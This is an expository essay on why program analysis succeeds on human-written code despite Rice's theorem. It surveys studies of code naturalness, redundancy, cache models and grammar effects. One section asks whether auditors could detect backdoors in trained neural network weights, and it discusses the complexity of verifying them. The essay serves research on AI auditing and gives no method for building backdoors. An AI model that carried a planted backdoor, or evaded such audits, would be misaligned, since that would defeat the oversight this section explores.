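# The regularity of human-written source code, and whether trained neural network weights have anything like it

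## Why program analysis works on real code: the explanation from regularity

Static analysis examines a program's text for properties or errors without running the program. Compilers have used it since the early 1960s to make programs faster, and programmers now also use it to find bugs, such as a division by zero, a variable that the program reads before giving it a value, or a loop that never ends. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) describes its aim as automatically answering questions about the possible behaviours of programs. A theorem from 1953 rules out any algorithm that answers such questions correctly for every program, yet the tools work well enough that programmers depend on them. One explanation is that people write code in repetitive and conventional ways, so programmers run the tools on only a small and orderly part of all possible programs. Whether this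 explanation is right also matters for inspecting trained neural networks, whose inner workings nobody writes by hand.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, considered programs that take a whole number and either return a number or run for ever. Each program has a set of numbers that it can return. Rice proved that if a class contains some of these sets but not all of them, no algorithm can determine for every program, correctly and in finite time, whether the program's set belongs to the class. Textbooks usually state the result in terms of behaviour. They call a property of what programs compute non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and the theorem is that no algorithm decides such a property for every program.

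The proof of any single case is short. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Møller and Schwartzbach suppose that an analyser could always tell whether a variable x keeps the same value throughout a run. We could then give it a program that sets x to 17, runs some other program J, and changes x to 18 if J finishes. In this program x stays at 17 exactly when J never halts, so the analyser could decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Endless loops are not the only difficulty, because Møller and Schwartzbach also show that no analysis can decide whether a program may fail, even if the analysis has to be right only about programs that halt on every input.

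Rice's theorem is narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns what programs do, and many questions about their text are easy to answer. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be settled by counting. The theorem also concerns only a single method that must work for all programs. Rice remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". For any finite collection of programs, a correct table of answers exists, and looking up an answer in it is an algorithm. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to the finite set of programs that people have written so far.

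Somebody still has to work out what belongs in the table, and that can be hard. Møller and Schwartzbach give a two-line program that reads three integers and tests whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether any input makes the test succeed was an open question from 1954 until 2019, when it was answered after more than a million hours of computing. Programs that people write could in principle contain many questions this hard.

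### What the tools give up

Practical tools don't try to give the right answer every time. A compiler can safely replace a variable with a constant only if the variable never changes, so its analysis must answer "yes" only when that is certain and "unknown" otherwise. Bug finders can raise false alarms, which are warnings about correct code, or they can miss errors. Researchers call a verification tool sound if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for, however many false alarms it raises. Many analysers for real languages give up some soundness to run faster and raise fewer false alarms, since, as Møller and Schwartzbach observe, nobody will use a bug finder that raises too many.

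Another approach is to restrict the language. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), halting is decidable for some languages that are still expressive enough for writing device drivers, the programs that operate a computer's hardware. Type systems also restrict a language. They reject programs that combine values in nonsensical ways, such as adding a number to a list, but in doing so they also reject some harmless programs, such as a function that applies its argument to itself. This limitation rarely bothers programmers, presumably because they seldom want to write such a function.

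Allowing an analyser to answer "unknown" explains how such a tool can exist, but not how it can be useful, since an analyser that answered "unknown" to everything would never be wrong. Møller and Schwartzbach write that it is often possible to build tools that give useful answers "for most realistic programs". Their claim is limited to realistic programs, so something about the programs people write must keep the "unknown" answers rare.

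One possible explanation is that much real code is simple. In *Sub-Turing Islands in the Wild*, Barr, Binkley and colleagues (2019) measured how much real code is simple enough for an exact answer. Their tool checks each method (a named block of code) and marks those for which it can guarantee that the halting question is decidable. A method with a loop that might not end does not qualify. In 1,100 Android applications with over two million methods, 55% qualified. Many of these do very little, such as returning a stored value, and the share fell to 22% once the simplest methods were removed. Both figures are lower bounds because the tool misses some methods that should qualify. Still, most of the remaining methods have not been shown to be simple in this sense. Simplicity also differs from conventionality, since a method with no loops would qualify even if nobody had ever written another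 like it.

### Three things that "regular" can mean

Writers on this subject use "regularity" for at least three properties of code. One is repetition, where the same or nearly the same fragment appears in many unrelated programs. Another is predictability, where a reader who has seen the beginning of a line can guess the rest. Third, code may follow rules. For example, a program that takes a lock (a claim to exclusive use of some shared data) must later release it.

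Software researchers took their standard measure of predictability from the study of natural language. A token is the smallest unit of program text, such as a keyword, name, operator or bracket; `return result.size` has four, counting the dot. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. The simplest useful kind is the n-gram model, which predicts each token from the n−1 tokens before it. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) explains how to build one by counting. To estimate how likely `10` is after the three tokens `; i <`, a 4-gram model counts how often `; i < 10` occurs in a large body of code and divides by how often `; i <` occurs followed by any token. If `; i <` occurs 2,000 times and `10` follows 100 times, the estimate is 0.05.

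Counting alone is inadequate because it gives a probability of zero to any sequence missing from the body of code. Most sequences will be missing, since a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10¹² possible sequences of three. Hindle and colleagues therefore use smoothing, which shifts a little probability from sequences that appear in the code to those that don't.

Cross-entropy then measures how well the model predicts a new piece of code. For n tokens it is

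H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(token | context)

where p(token | context) is the probability that the model gave to each token in view of the tokens before it. The quantity −log₂ p is the surprise of one token, in bits. It is 0 for a token that the model was certain of, and it grows by 1 each time the probability halves. Suppose that a model gives the four tokens of `return result.size` the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The surprises are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, which add up to 7, and the cross-entropy is 7/4 = 1.75 bits per token. That is about the uncertainty of choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens at each step, since 2 to the power 1.75 is roughly 3.4. A model that knew nothing, and spread its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 10,000, would score 13.3 bits.

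The naturalness of a piece of code is how well a language model trained on other code can predict it, so lower cross-entropy means more natural code. The score depends on the model as well as the code. A line full of one company's private abbreviations may be much easier to predict for a model trained on that company's software than for a model trained on anything else.

Evidence that code is natural does not by itself show that it obeys rules. A function that takes a lock and never releases it can consist entirely of common, predictable phrases. A 4-gram model looks back only three tokens, so it cannot connect the lock to a missing release that belongs forty lines later. Conversely, a correct function with unusual variable names will score poorly without breaking any rule that matters. Repetition does not show that code obeys rules either, because programmers copy faulty fragments as readily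 as sound ones.

### The argument in four premises

The regularity explanation holds that program analysis succeeds partly because real code follows shared patterns that tools can exploit. It draws on the conjecture of Hindle and colleagues that the programs people actually write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive". Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, put the idea more broadly, as a hypothesis that software is a form of human communication, that large collections of code statistically resemble collections of ordinary text, and that tools can make use of the resemblance. To get from there to a claim about finding faults, one needs four premises:

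1. Real code is regular.
2. The regularity comes from authors who follow shared rules.
3. Code that departs from the rules is often faulty.
4. The checker can read the units that it compares.

The premise about authors matters because the source of a pattern affects what a departure from it means, even though a tool could exploit the pattern without knowing its source. If all the regularity came from the grammar of the programming language, every program that compiles would share it, including the faulty ones, so it would not help distinguish faulty programs from correct ones. Allamanis and colleagues instead attribute the regularity to developers' preference for writing and reading conventional code, because it is easier to understand and maintain. They point out that code has two audiences, the computer that executes it and the people who read it. Names, layout and the order of methods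 make no difference to what most programs do, and exist largely for the human readers.

Variable names give a checker evidence that lies outside the scope of Rice's theorem. If a variable is named `bytesRemaining` and some line lets it go negative, the name is a reason to suspect a mistake. Analysing the program's behaviour alone could not provide that reason, because the program would behave the same way if the variable were called `q`.

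The step from departure to fault seems the weakest. Some code is unusual because it does something new, or because its author had an unusual requirement. How often a departure from common practice is an error has to be measured, and the answer may differ between kinds of rules. The step is attractive because a checker seldom has a full statement of what a program ought to do. Common practice can stand in for the missing specification, and some bug finders use it this way, inferring from the code what its programmers must have believed.

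A checker that reports one unreleased lock among a thousand released ones must also be able to group them all as cases of the same operation. This is usually easy in code because the calls share a name. The name identifies a reference population, which is the set of items the checker compares each item with to classify it as normal or deviant.

Program analysis may also work on real code because the code is simple, because its modular design lets a tool study it in small pieces, or because well-chosen approximations discard detail irrelevant to the question being asked. Several of these explanations, including regularity, could be true together.

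### The auditor's question about trained networks

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. In the most common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and the trained weights then determine what the network does. An auditor who receives the weights wants to know whether the network can behave harmfully. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) states several such questions precisely, including whether the network contains a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

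*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can check whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial standard for its outputs, and concludes that safety has to come from the design of the system. The argument is valid for models that can compute whatever a program can. It does not apply to a network with inputs of fixed size and numbers of finite precision, because such a network has finitely many possible inputs and an algorithm could try them all. The question is therefore decidable in principle, but even a small greyscale image, 28 pixels square with 8 bits per pixel, allows 2 to the power 6,272 inputs, which is too many to check one by one.

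*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of deciding whether any input makes a network give a particular output, for one form of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The problem is undecidable for idealised transformers with no limit on input length. It becomes decidable if the length is bounded or if the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. The finite argument would not cover a system that writes text and reads it back with no limit on length or memory, so Rice's theorem could apply to it.

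Where the question is decidable, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) studies networks in which signals pass once from input to output. Deciding whether an input within given linear limits can produce an output within given linear limits is NP-complete for these networks, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which is either on (passing its sum along) or off (giving zero). If one knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but n units can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations. The problem remains hard even when the weights have fixed precision. In Wurm's analysis, searching for a backdoor is harder still, because the auditor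 must determine whether some trigger works on all the inputs in question, and checking each candidate trigger is itself hard. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that going beyond a few million neurons remains a challenge for verification tools.

Like Rice's theorem, these results are about the worst case. Wurm notes that a problem this hard "may still have easy instances". In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses hardness results to argue against general guarantees for AI systems, but grants that such results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Trained networks might be among the easier instances, as the programs people write seem to be.

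The auditor also lacks a specification. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that formal methods need a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that anyone who had one would probably not need a neural network. A method that looks for departures from common practice would therefore be welcome. But the lecture notes also observe that a machine writes or trains these networks, so the most obvious explanation for regular code, that programmers want other people to understand it, does not apply to weights. For this method to work on weights, something else would have to make them regular, and a planted fault would have to disturb the pattern. The auditor would also need to know which parts of two networks to compare, without names to match the weights by.

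## Corpus studies of how repetitive code is

Researchers test the first premise, that real code is regular, by measuring how much of the text repeats in large collections of code, called corpora. Some measure how much of a program could be copied from other programs, and others measure how well a language model predicts the next token in a program. Both kinds of study find a great deal of repetition, but most of it spans only a few lines, and much of it is specific to one project.

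### How much of a program already exists elsewhere

In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, Gabel and Su (2010) imagine a programmer who can write only by copying and pasting from all the code ever written, and ask how much of a new program she could complete. To approximate all existing code, they collected 6,000 open-source projects, most of them from Fedora, a version of Linux. The projects were written in C, C++ and Java and contained about 420 million lines. Gabel and Su then measured how much of each project the programmer could assemble from existing code.

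How much code counts as redundant depends on the length of the pieces being matched. A token is redundant at a given length if it lies inside at least one piece of that length that occurs elsewhere in the corpus. One of the study's examples is the line `if ((path[dlen] == '/'))`, which has 11 tokens. Suppose the only similar code elsewhere is `while (path[dlen] == '/') ++dlen;`. The two lines share a run of eight tokens, from the bracket before `path` to the bracket after `'/'`, so 8/11 of the line is redundant with pieces of eight tokens and none of it is with pieces of nine.

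Gabel and Su measured redundancy twice, once with the original names and once with names replaced by placeholders, so that `path[dlen]` would match `name[len]`. The table gives the percentage of the median project that was redundant.

| Length of piece (tokens) | C, names kept | C, names replaced | C++, names kept | C++, names replaced | Java, names kept | Java, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
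| 6 | 63.3 | 98.3 | 54.5 | 97.9 | 69.5 | 98.2 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 59.5 | 3.2 | 48.1 | 9.6 | 72.2 |
| 35 | 4.1 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 23.0 |
| 77 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 120 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Gabel and Su place most of the repetition between 6 and 40 tokens, or roughly one to seven lines. Most of it is gone by 20 tokens when names are kept, but when names are replaced it is still substantial at 20 and small by 35. They also measured 30 active projects at more closely spaced lengths, and in 29 of them they found no significant redundancy beyond 60 tokens. Exact matching misses some similar code, and when they let one token in a 20-token piece differ, the redundancy figure for C with names replaced rose from 59.5% to 79.6%.

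Near-total redundancy at six tokens is easy to reach, because a single match anywhere in 420 million lines is enough. The call `f(a, b)` already has six tokens, so once placeholders replace the names, almost any call with two arguments will match. The figures at 20 tokens are more informative. People who copy code usually leave its names alone, so the wide gap at that length between the counts with and without placeholders suggests that many programmers wrote the same few lines independently and chose their own names. At 77 tokens and above, the two counts are nearly equal, and the remaining redundancy is probably deliberate copying.

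Gabel and Su tested whether a larger corpus would turn up more matches for one project, a strategy game called freecol. They started with about 1,000 corpus files and repeatedly doubled the number, up to 600,000. Redundancy rose quickly at first, but its growth had slowed dramatically before they had used half the files. One project is weak evidence, though the three languages also gave similar results.

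Repetition falls off as code fragments get longer, so a function of 100 tokens will rarely have a near-identical match in another project. A bug finder that looks for departures from common practice therefore has to compare smaller units, such as a single call or a few consecutive statements.

### How well a model predicts the next token

Gabel and Su's measure treats a fragment that occurs once the same as one that occurs a million times, whereas cross-entropy takes frequency into account. Hindle and colleagues used cross-entropy to compare code with English. Their code came from ten Java projects, ranging from about 62,000 to 1.5 million lines, and 593 applications from Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in ten categories such as graphics, mail and web. For English, they combined two standard collections, the Brown and Gutenberg corpora, totaling about 3.8 million tokens.

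After removing comments from the code, they tested each corpus against itself by ten-fold cross-validation. They trained a model on 90% of the lines, measured its cross-entropy on the other 10%, did this ten times with different splits, and averaged the results. They repeated the procedure for n-gram models from n = 1, which uses only the overall frequency of each token, to n = 10.

If every distinct token in a Java project were equally likely, the cross-entropy would be between 13 and 17 bits. With an n-gram model, the cross-entropy of English fell from about 10 bits at n = 1 to just under 8 at n = 10. The Java projects scored lower at every n, some of them below 2 bits. Eight bits corresponds to choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to choosing among four. For both English and Java, cross-entropy dropped steeply and then leveled off at n = 3 or 4, so the two or three preceding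 tokens supply nearly all the information that an n-gram model can use.

Hindle and colleagues then trained a model with n = 3 on each Java project and tested it on the other nine. For every project, the model trained on its own code predicted it better than any model trained on another project. The test was partly a check on whether Java's grammar, which all ten projects share, could account for the low scores. It also shows that much of the regularity is specific to a project, in its vocabulary and the ways it usually calls its own functions. The same pattern held for categories of software. In the 2016 version of the paper, the Ubuntu categories scored between 3 and 4.5 bits when the training code came from the same category, and a median of 5 to 5.5 bits when it came from the others.

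The comparison with English is not quite fair, because each Java model was trained on a single project, while the English model was trained on a mixture of novels, journalism and other prose. One newspaper's reports might have been a better match for one project. The Ubuntu figures weaken this objection somewhat, since even a model trained on unrelated kinds of software scored well below the 8 bits of English. Splitting the data by lines also helped the Java models, because part of a file could be in the training data and the rest in the test data.

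New names cause a further difficulty. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, point out that English text soon runs out of new words, but programmers keep inventing names. Many studies replace rare or unseen names with a single "unknown" token, so the model only has to predict that some new name comes next, not which one. In one of Hellendoorn and Devanbu's tests, a 6-gram model scored 2.64 bits with a vocabulary of about 74,000 tokens and 5.54 bits with no such limit. Hindle and colleagues also used a shared probability for unknown tokens, so their figures for code may be too low, and code's advantage over English too large. After correcting for this, a model should still predict its own project better than a foreign one, because the foreign project contains more names the model has never seen, and the shared token reduces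 the bits counted for exactly those names.

Hindle and colleagues put this predictability to use by adding a 3-gram model to Eclipse, a code editor that suggests the next token from the rules of Java. They set aside 40 files from each of five projects and had the combined tool predict every token. It made 33% to 67% more correct suggestions than Eclipse alone for tokens of up to six characters, and 3% to 16% more for longer ones. About half of the model's correct suggestions were names from the project rather than Java keywords, so the model had learnt more than the usual order of keywords.

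### Local repetition and the cache model

A programmer who names a variable `retryCount` will probably use it several more times in the next few lines, and may never use it after that. An ordinary n-gram model does not capture this pattern, because it averages over the whole training corpus, where `retryCount` may be rare or absent. Tu, Su and Devanbu, in *On the Localness of Software* (2014), therefore added a cache, a second n-gram model that counts only sequences from the nearby code. Allamanis and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work on speech and natural language.

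Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, who later used this model to test whether faulty lines are less predictable, give its formula as

P(token) = γ/(γ + H) · P_ngram(token) + H/(γ + H) · P_cache(token)

Both probabilities on the right depend on the preceding tokens, H is the number of times those tokens have occurred in the cache, and γ is a positive constant. When H is 0, only the general model's probability counts, and the cache gains weight as H grows. Suppose γ is 1 and the preceding tokens have occurred three times in the file, followed each time by `retryCount`. If the general model gives `retryCount` a probability of 0.01, the combined probability is ¼ × 0.01 + ¾ × 1, or about 0.75. The surprise of the token falls from 6.6 bits to 0.4.

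Hellendoorn and Devanbu measured the gain from adding a cache on Java code from GitHub. They used a corpus that Allamanis and Sutton had assembled to train the first language model of code on over a billion tokens, described in *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling* (2013). Hellendoorn and Devanbu trained on 1% of it (107 projects, 16 million tokens) and tested on 38 other projects. When the model could learn from each file after scoring it, the cache lowered the cross-entropy from 5.54 to 3.43 bits. When the model had access to everything in the project except the file under test, as it would when a programmer edits an existing program, the cache lowered it from 5.30 to 3.32 bits.

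They also built a nested version, which keeps separate counts for each folder and gives more weight to folders closer to the file. Without a cache for the file, the nested model scored 2.94 bits in the second test, better than the ordinary model with a cache. Adding that cache lowered the score to 2.23 bits. Neighbouring files therefore help prediction nearly as much as earlier lines of the same file.

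Adding more code from elsewhere helped far less than the cache had. When Hellendoorn and Devanbu trained on the full corpus instead of 1% of it, their best n-gram model, which already used the nested counts and the cache, improved by only 0.06 bits. Neural models can use longer contexts than n-gram models can, but the neural model in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) also has a cache for names that occurred earlier in the code.

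A checker that used all the Java on GitHub as its reference population would therefore flag many lines that are routine in their own project. With a narrower population, it could miss a bad habit that a whole project shares.

### Copied files

Some repetition comes from copying whole files. *DéjàVu* (Lopes et al., 2017) examined 4.5 million GitHub projects in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, leaving out forks, which are declared copies of other projects. The projects contained more than 400 million files but only 85 million distinct ones, so about four files in five duplicated another. Much of the duplication comes from programmers storing complete copies of JavaScript libraries inside their own projects.

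Copies can make code look more predictable than it is. If a library appears in both the training and test projects, the model has already counted every sequence in it, so predicting it again is little evidence of how well the model predicts new code. Suppose copied files make up a fifth of the test tokens and score 0.5 bits per token, while the rest score 5 bits. The average is then 4.1 bits, nearly a bit better than the model's score on new code. Keeping training and test projects separate does not prevent this, because different projects can contain the same file.

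As a precaution, Gabel and Su excluded matches between files with the same contents or the same name, and they skipped the opening lines that list which libraries a file uses, since these are alike in many programs. One of the 30 projects they studied closely, a text editor called npp, still had high redundancy at lengths where the others had almost none. A code generator had produced more than half of its source code, and at least one other project in the corpus presumably contained the same output.

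The ten Java projects that Hindle and colleagues studied include Maven 2 and Maven 3, two versions of one tool that presumably share code. A language model trained on either version still predicted that version's code better than a model trained on the other did, so any code they shared did not remove the difference between projects.

Duplicated files still count as repetition, and a person who has inspected a library need not inspect an identical copy. But they are poor evidence that programmers tend to write similar code, since one person wrote the file and the others copied it.

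### Mining idioms

*Mining Idioms from Source Code* (Allamanis and Sutton, 2014) presented Haggis, a tool that automatically finds idioms, which are code patterns that recur across programs and serve a recognisable purpose. Redundancy and cross-entropy do not identify which patterns recur. Idioms usually have gaps that each programmer fills differently, and these gaps are often too long for an n-gram model to span.

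Haggis works on syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure. A loop, for example, is a node with branches for its condition and its body. An ordinary probabilistic grammar builds a tree one node at a time and assigns a probability to each choice. Haggis uses a tree substitution grammar, which can also insert a fragment of several nodes in one step. If a fragment takes ten choices to build, each with probability 1/2, building it node by node has a probability of about 1/1,000. If programmers use that fragment in one of every 50 places where it could go, a single rule with probability 1/50 describes the code much better.

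The grammar could have a rule for any fragment, even one that occurs only once, so Haggis discourages unnecessary rules with a prior distribution that favours small fragments and the reuse of fragments already in the grammar. It then repeatedly resamples how to cut the trees into fragments, and keeps the fragments that recur often enough. A fragment that stops before the end of a branch leaves a gap for other code.

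One idiom that Haggis found comes from programs for Android phones. Here `$cursor` stands for any variable of the right type, and `$body` for any code:

```
try {
    if ($cursor.moveToFirst()) {
        $body
    }
} finally {
    $cursor.close();
}
```

A cursor steps through the results of a database query. The code moves to the first result, does something with it if there is one, and closes the cursor in a `finally` block, which runs even if the code above it fails. Allamanis and Sutton found that the idioms they mined recurred across projects and were more common in the example code on a question-and-answer site for programmers.

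Haggis finds what programmers often do, but it doesn't flag code that departs from those patterns. A checker could perhaps use this idiom to flag functions that use a cursor and never close it, but somebody would still have to establish that leaving out the last step is a mistake, since another function might close the cursor.

### Causes and correctness

Low cross-entropy can come from a strict grammar, shared programming conventions, copied files or a code generator, and researchers can't tell which from the score. The npp editor is a clear example of highly repetitive code whose repetition has little to do with what human readers find easy to follow. To separate the causes, researchers have to remove or vary one of them and measure again.

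These measurements also do not show that code is correct, since faulty code can be repetitive too. Hindle and colleagues hypothesise that, because programs are repetitive, facts about their behaviour that are hard to establish by analysis may usually show up in surface patterns that are easy to detect. One example is `strcat`, a C function that joins two pieces of text without checking that there is room for the result. A call to it is evidence, though not proof, that the program may write past the end of its memory. But `strcat` is a standard function that C programmers have used for decades, so a dangerous call to it could be entirely predictable to a model trained on their code.

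## Whether grammar or authors make code regular

Java requires a bracket after `while` and a semicolon after most statements, so a language model can predict many tokens of a Java program without learning anything about programmers' habits. The low cross-entropy of code might come mainly from such tokens, and this kind of regularity would not help find faults.

### Punctuation and keywords

In *Natural Software Revisited*, Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019) argue that much of the regularity in earlier measurements came from grammar. They removed syntax tokens from code, namely separators such as brackets and semicolons, keywords such as `if`, and operators such as `+`, and found that what remained was only slightly more predictable than English.

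Rahman's master's thesis, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code and its Application* (2018), contains an earlier version of the paper and gives figures for 134 open-source projects in seven languages. Syntax tokens made up 59% of the Java code and between 41% (Ruby) and 61% (C#) of the code in the other languages. Removing them raised the cross-entropy of Java by 90% for a 3-gram model and roughly doubled it for the longest n-grams. The effect varied a good deal between languages, and the increase for a 3-gram model was only 13% in Scala, where 54% of the tokens are syntax.

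Cross-entropy is an average over tokens that differ greatly in difficulty, so removing the easy ones can raise it a lot. Suppose a passage has six syntax tokens at 0.5 bits each and four names at 5 bits each. The average is 2.3 bits with the syntax tokens and 5 bits without them, although the names are no harder to predict.

Rahman compared Java with about 3,400 English books from the Gutenberg collection. The English needed up to 2.9 times as many bits per token as complete Java code, but only 1.5 times as many as Java without syntax tokens. He then replaced the books with 200,000 posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with their code removed. For models that use at least one preceding token, this English needed only 1.1 to 1.2 times as many bits per token as Java without syntax tokens. Much of the apparent difference between code and English could therefore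 come from the books' wide range of subjects.

Rahman also objects that the projects Hindle and colleagues used to test models across projects were all in Java, so they shared a grammar. A shared grammar can't explain why each model did better on its own project, but the test doesn't show how much of the predictability is due to grammar.

Some names are far more regular than others. Java comes with a standard library of ready-made functions, so programs for banks and hospitals open a file with the same library calls. A class called `BankAccount`, however, probably belongs to one program. Rahman found that library names alone were more predictable than Java with all its names but no syntax tokens, which took about 30% more bits per token. This regularity favours bug finders that compare how different programs use the same library.

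Rahman then compared sequences of tokens with program graphs. Each node in such a graph is an operation, such as a method call or a loop, and the edges link operations that follow one another, control one another or pass data between them. For graphs of two, three and four nodes, the most common 20% of each size accounted for 81%, 73% and 72% of occurrences. For sequences of two, three and four tokens, the figures were 76%, 58% and 51%. One four-node graph, representing a loop that reads each key and its value from a table, occurs in more than 20 classes of the database program Neo4j. In the four examples Rahman prints, the same operations take between 30 and 38 tokens, and the sequences all differ.

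Part of this advantage is automatic, because the graphs leave out variable names, and Gabel and Su had already found that code looks much more repetitive once placeholders replace its names. But leaving out such details can help a checker, because a graph can link the opening of a file to its closing even when a programmer has put other code in between. Not every representation of structure makes code easier to predict. In *Bringing Structure to Naturalness*, Pârtachi and Sugiyama (2025) trained a neural model on syntax trees. It was competitive with n-gram models for Ruby but did worse for Java and Python.

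### Taking the grammar out of English too

Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, also removed the syntax tokens from code, and found that code was still more predictable than English, by a wider margin. From English they removed punctuation and 196 common words and contractions, such as articles and pronouns, which serve grammar more than subject matter. This left mostly names in the code, and nouns, verbs and adjectives in the English. The median difference between Java and English rose from about 3 bits per token to 5.5 with an n-gram model, and from 4.3 to 6.6 with a neural model. The gap also widened for C, Ruby, Clojure and Haskell.

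The two results conflict less than they seem to. A later paper, *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), points out that Rahman and colleagues always compared code with English that had already lost its grammatical words. The ratio of 2.9 therefore compares complete Java with English without its most predictable words. Only the ratio of 1.5 compares like with like, and there Java is still more predictable than English. Rahman and colleagues also reduced the words in the Stack Overflow posts to their stems, so that "opened" and "opening" would count as one word, which probably made that English look more regular than it is.

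The size of the remaining difference depends on the method. Rahman reports averages, while Casalnuovo and her co-authors report medians, which are less sensitive to the few very surprising names that a programmer has just invented. They also replaced all but the 75,000 most frequent tokens with a single "unknown" token, which favours code. But their counts of repeated phrases don't depend on this limit, and they still found that, once the grammatical tokens are removed, sequences of two or three names recur more often in code than sequences of two or three words do in English. Grammar therefore does not explain all of the regularity, though 5.5 bits may well overstate what is left.

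In a further experiment, Casalnuovo and colleagues gave the models the grammar instead of removing it. English grammar is often ambiguous. In "They saw the building with a telescope", the telescope may belong to the viewers or to the building, and a parse tree shows which. The researchers took parse trees that linguists had made by hand for English sentences, and syntax trees for Java code, and wrote each tree as a sequence in which grammatical categories come before the words they cover. They measured how well a model predicted only the words and code tokens, not the categories.

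With this help, 23% of the Java tokens were completely determined under the larger of the two neural models, compared with about 5% of the English ones. The median gap between the languages shrank from 3.4 bits to 0.9. By this measure, grammar accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference between Java and English.

People may fall back on familiar phrases when a language is hard to use or when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. Casalnuovo and colleagues tested this on kinds of English that share these conditions with code. The table gives the median differences in bits per token, measured with a neural model. General English in the table is the Brown corpus, a mixture of many kinds of prose.

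| Kind of English | Below general English | Above Java |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction novels | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Shakespeare | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| NASA directives | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Essays by mostly Korean learners | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Essays by Chinese learners | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| United States federal law | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Recipes | 5.1 | 1.1 |

The novels come from a single genre and the Shakespeare from a single author, so they serve as a control for narrow subject matter. They scored about 2 bits below general English, so narrowness explains only part of the drop for laws and recipes, which fell more than twice as far. Laws also repeat themselves locally, as code does. A cache of recent text improved prediction by about 1.2 bits for laws and 1.6 for Java, but did nothing for recipes or general English.

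The evidence about motive is still weak. Learners may repeat phrases because they know few others, and recipes may be predictable because most describe similar steps. Casalnuovo and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with their theory.

### Choosing between equivalent expressions

A more direct test is to compare different ways of writing code that does the same thing. Programmers can add one to a variable by writing `i = i + 1` or `i = 1 + i`. Both are grammatical and have the same effect, so if nearly everyone writes the first, the preference must come from people.

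Casalnuovo and colleagues applied this idea in 2019. They trained n-gram models on about 118 million tokens of Java, took expressions from other projects, and rewrote them without changing what they do. Some rewrites swapped the two sides of an addition, multiplication or comparison, so that `a <= b` became `b >= a`. Others added or removed unnecessary brackets, or exchanged the names of variables within a method. They then checked whether the models predicted the rewritten code less well than the original.

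Most of the changes made the code less predictable to the model. Swapping the sides of an addition or multiplication raised the average surprise by about 0.75 bits per token, which makes each token about 1.7 times less probable. When the model had a cache of nearby code, the increase was nearly 3 bits, or a factor of about eight, so programmers are even more consistent within a project than across projects. Reversing a comparison added 1.2 bits in Java and 1.7 in Python. Swapping variable names added about 0.7 bits when the variables had the same type and 1.7 when they had different types. Removing unnecessary brackets was the exception, and made no significant difference to the basic model.

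The preference for the original order also persisted when placeholders replaced the names and most of the literal values, so familiar words alone don't explain it. Automatic code generation is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers removed from the test code any line that editors typically generate or that occurred more than 100 times. They found almost nothing in the projects' style guides about the choices they had tested, so programmers seem to have settled on the same forms without written instructions.

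These experiments cover only small expressions. Programmers can organise a whole function in many more ways, and the results don't show that they agree on which to use.

The researchers then asked 60 people which versions they preferred. They recruited the participants through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and required them to answer three questions about Java code correctly. The participants had a median of 4.5 years' experience with Java. Each chose the line they preferred in 80 pairs of equivalent lines. Their choices matched the language model's 61.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority agreed with the model on 80% of the pairs with reversed comparisons, but on only half of those with added brackets. Participants tended to like extra brackets whether or not the model gave them a high probability.

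Agreement of 62% is modest, especially since the researchers chose pairs on which the model's scores differed most. Agreement would probably be lower for a typical pair. The study also measured what people like, not whether they understand familiar code faster or make fewer mistakes with it.

Casalnuovo and colleagues explain these findings with the idea, which Allamanis and colleagues had also used, that code has two audiences, computers and people. A computer follows the exact rules of the language, so it can work out what a program does even when the code is written in an unusual way. People do this more slowly and less reliably, and they understand familiar forms more easily. A programmer who wants others to follow the code therefore has a reason to choose, among equivalent forms, the one they expect. For example, a programmer could write the usual loop from `i = 0` to `i < n` in many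 other ways, but a reader would have to stop and work out whether the difference mattered.

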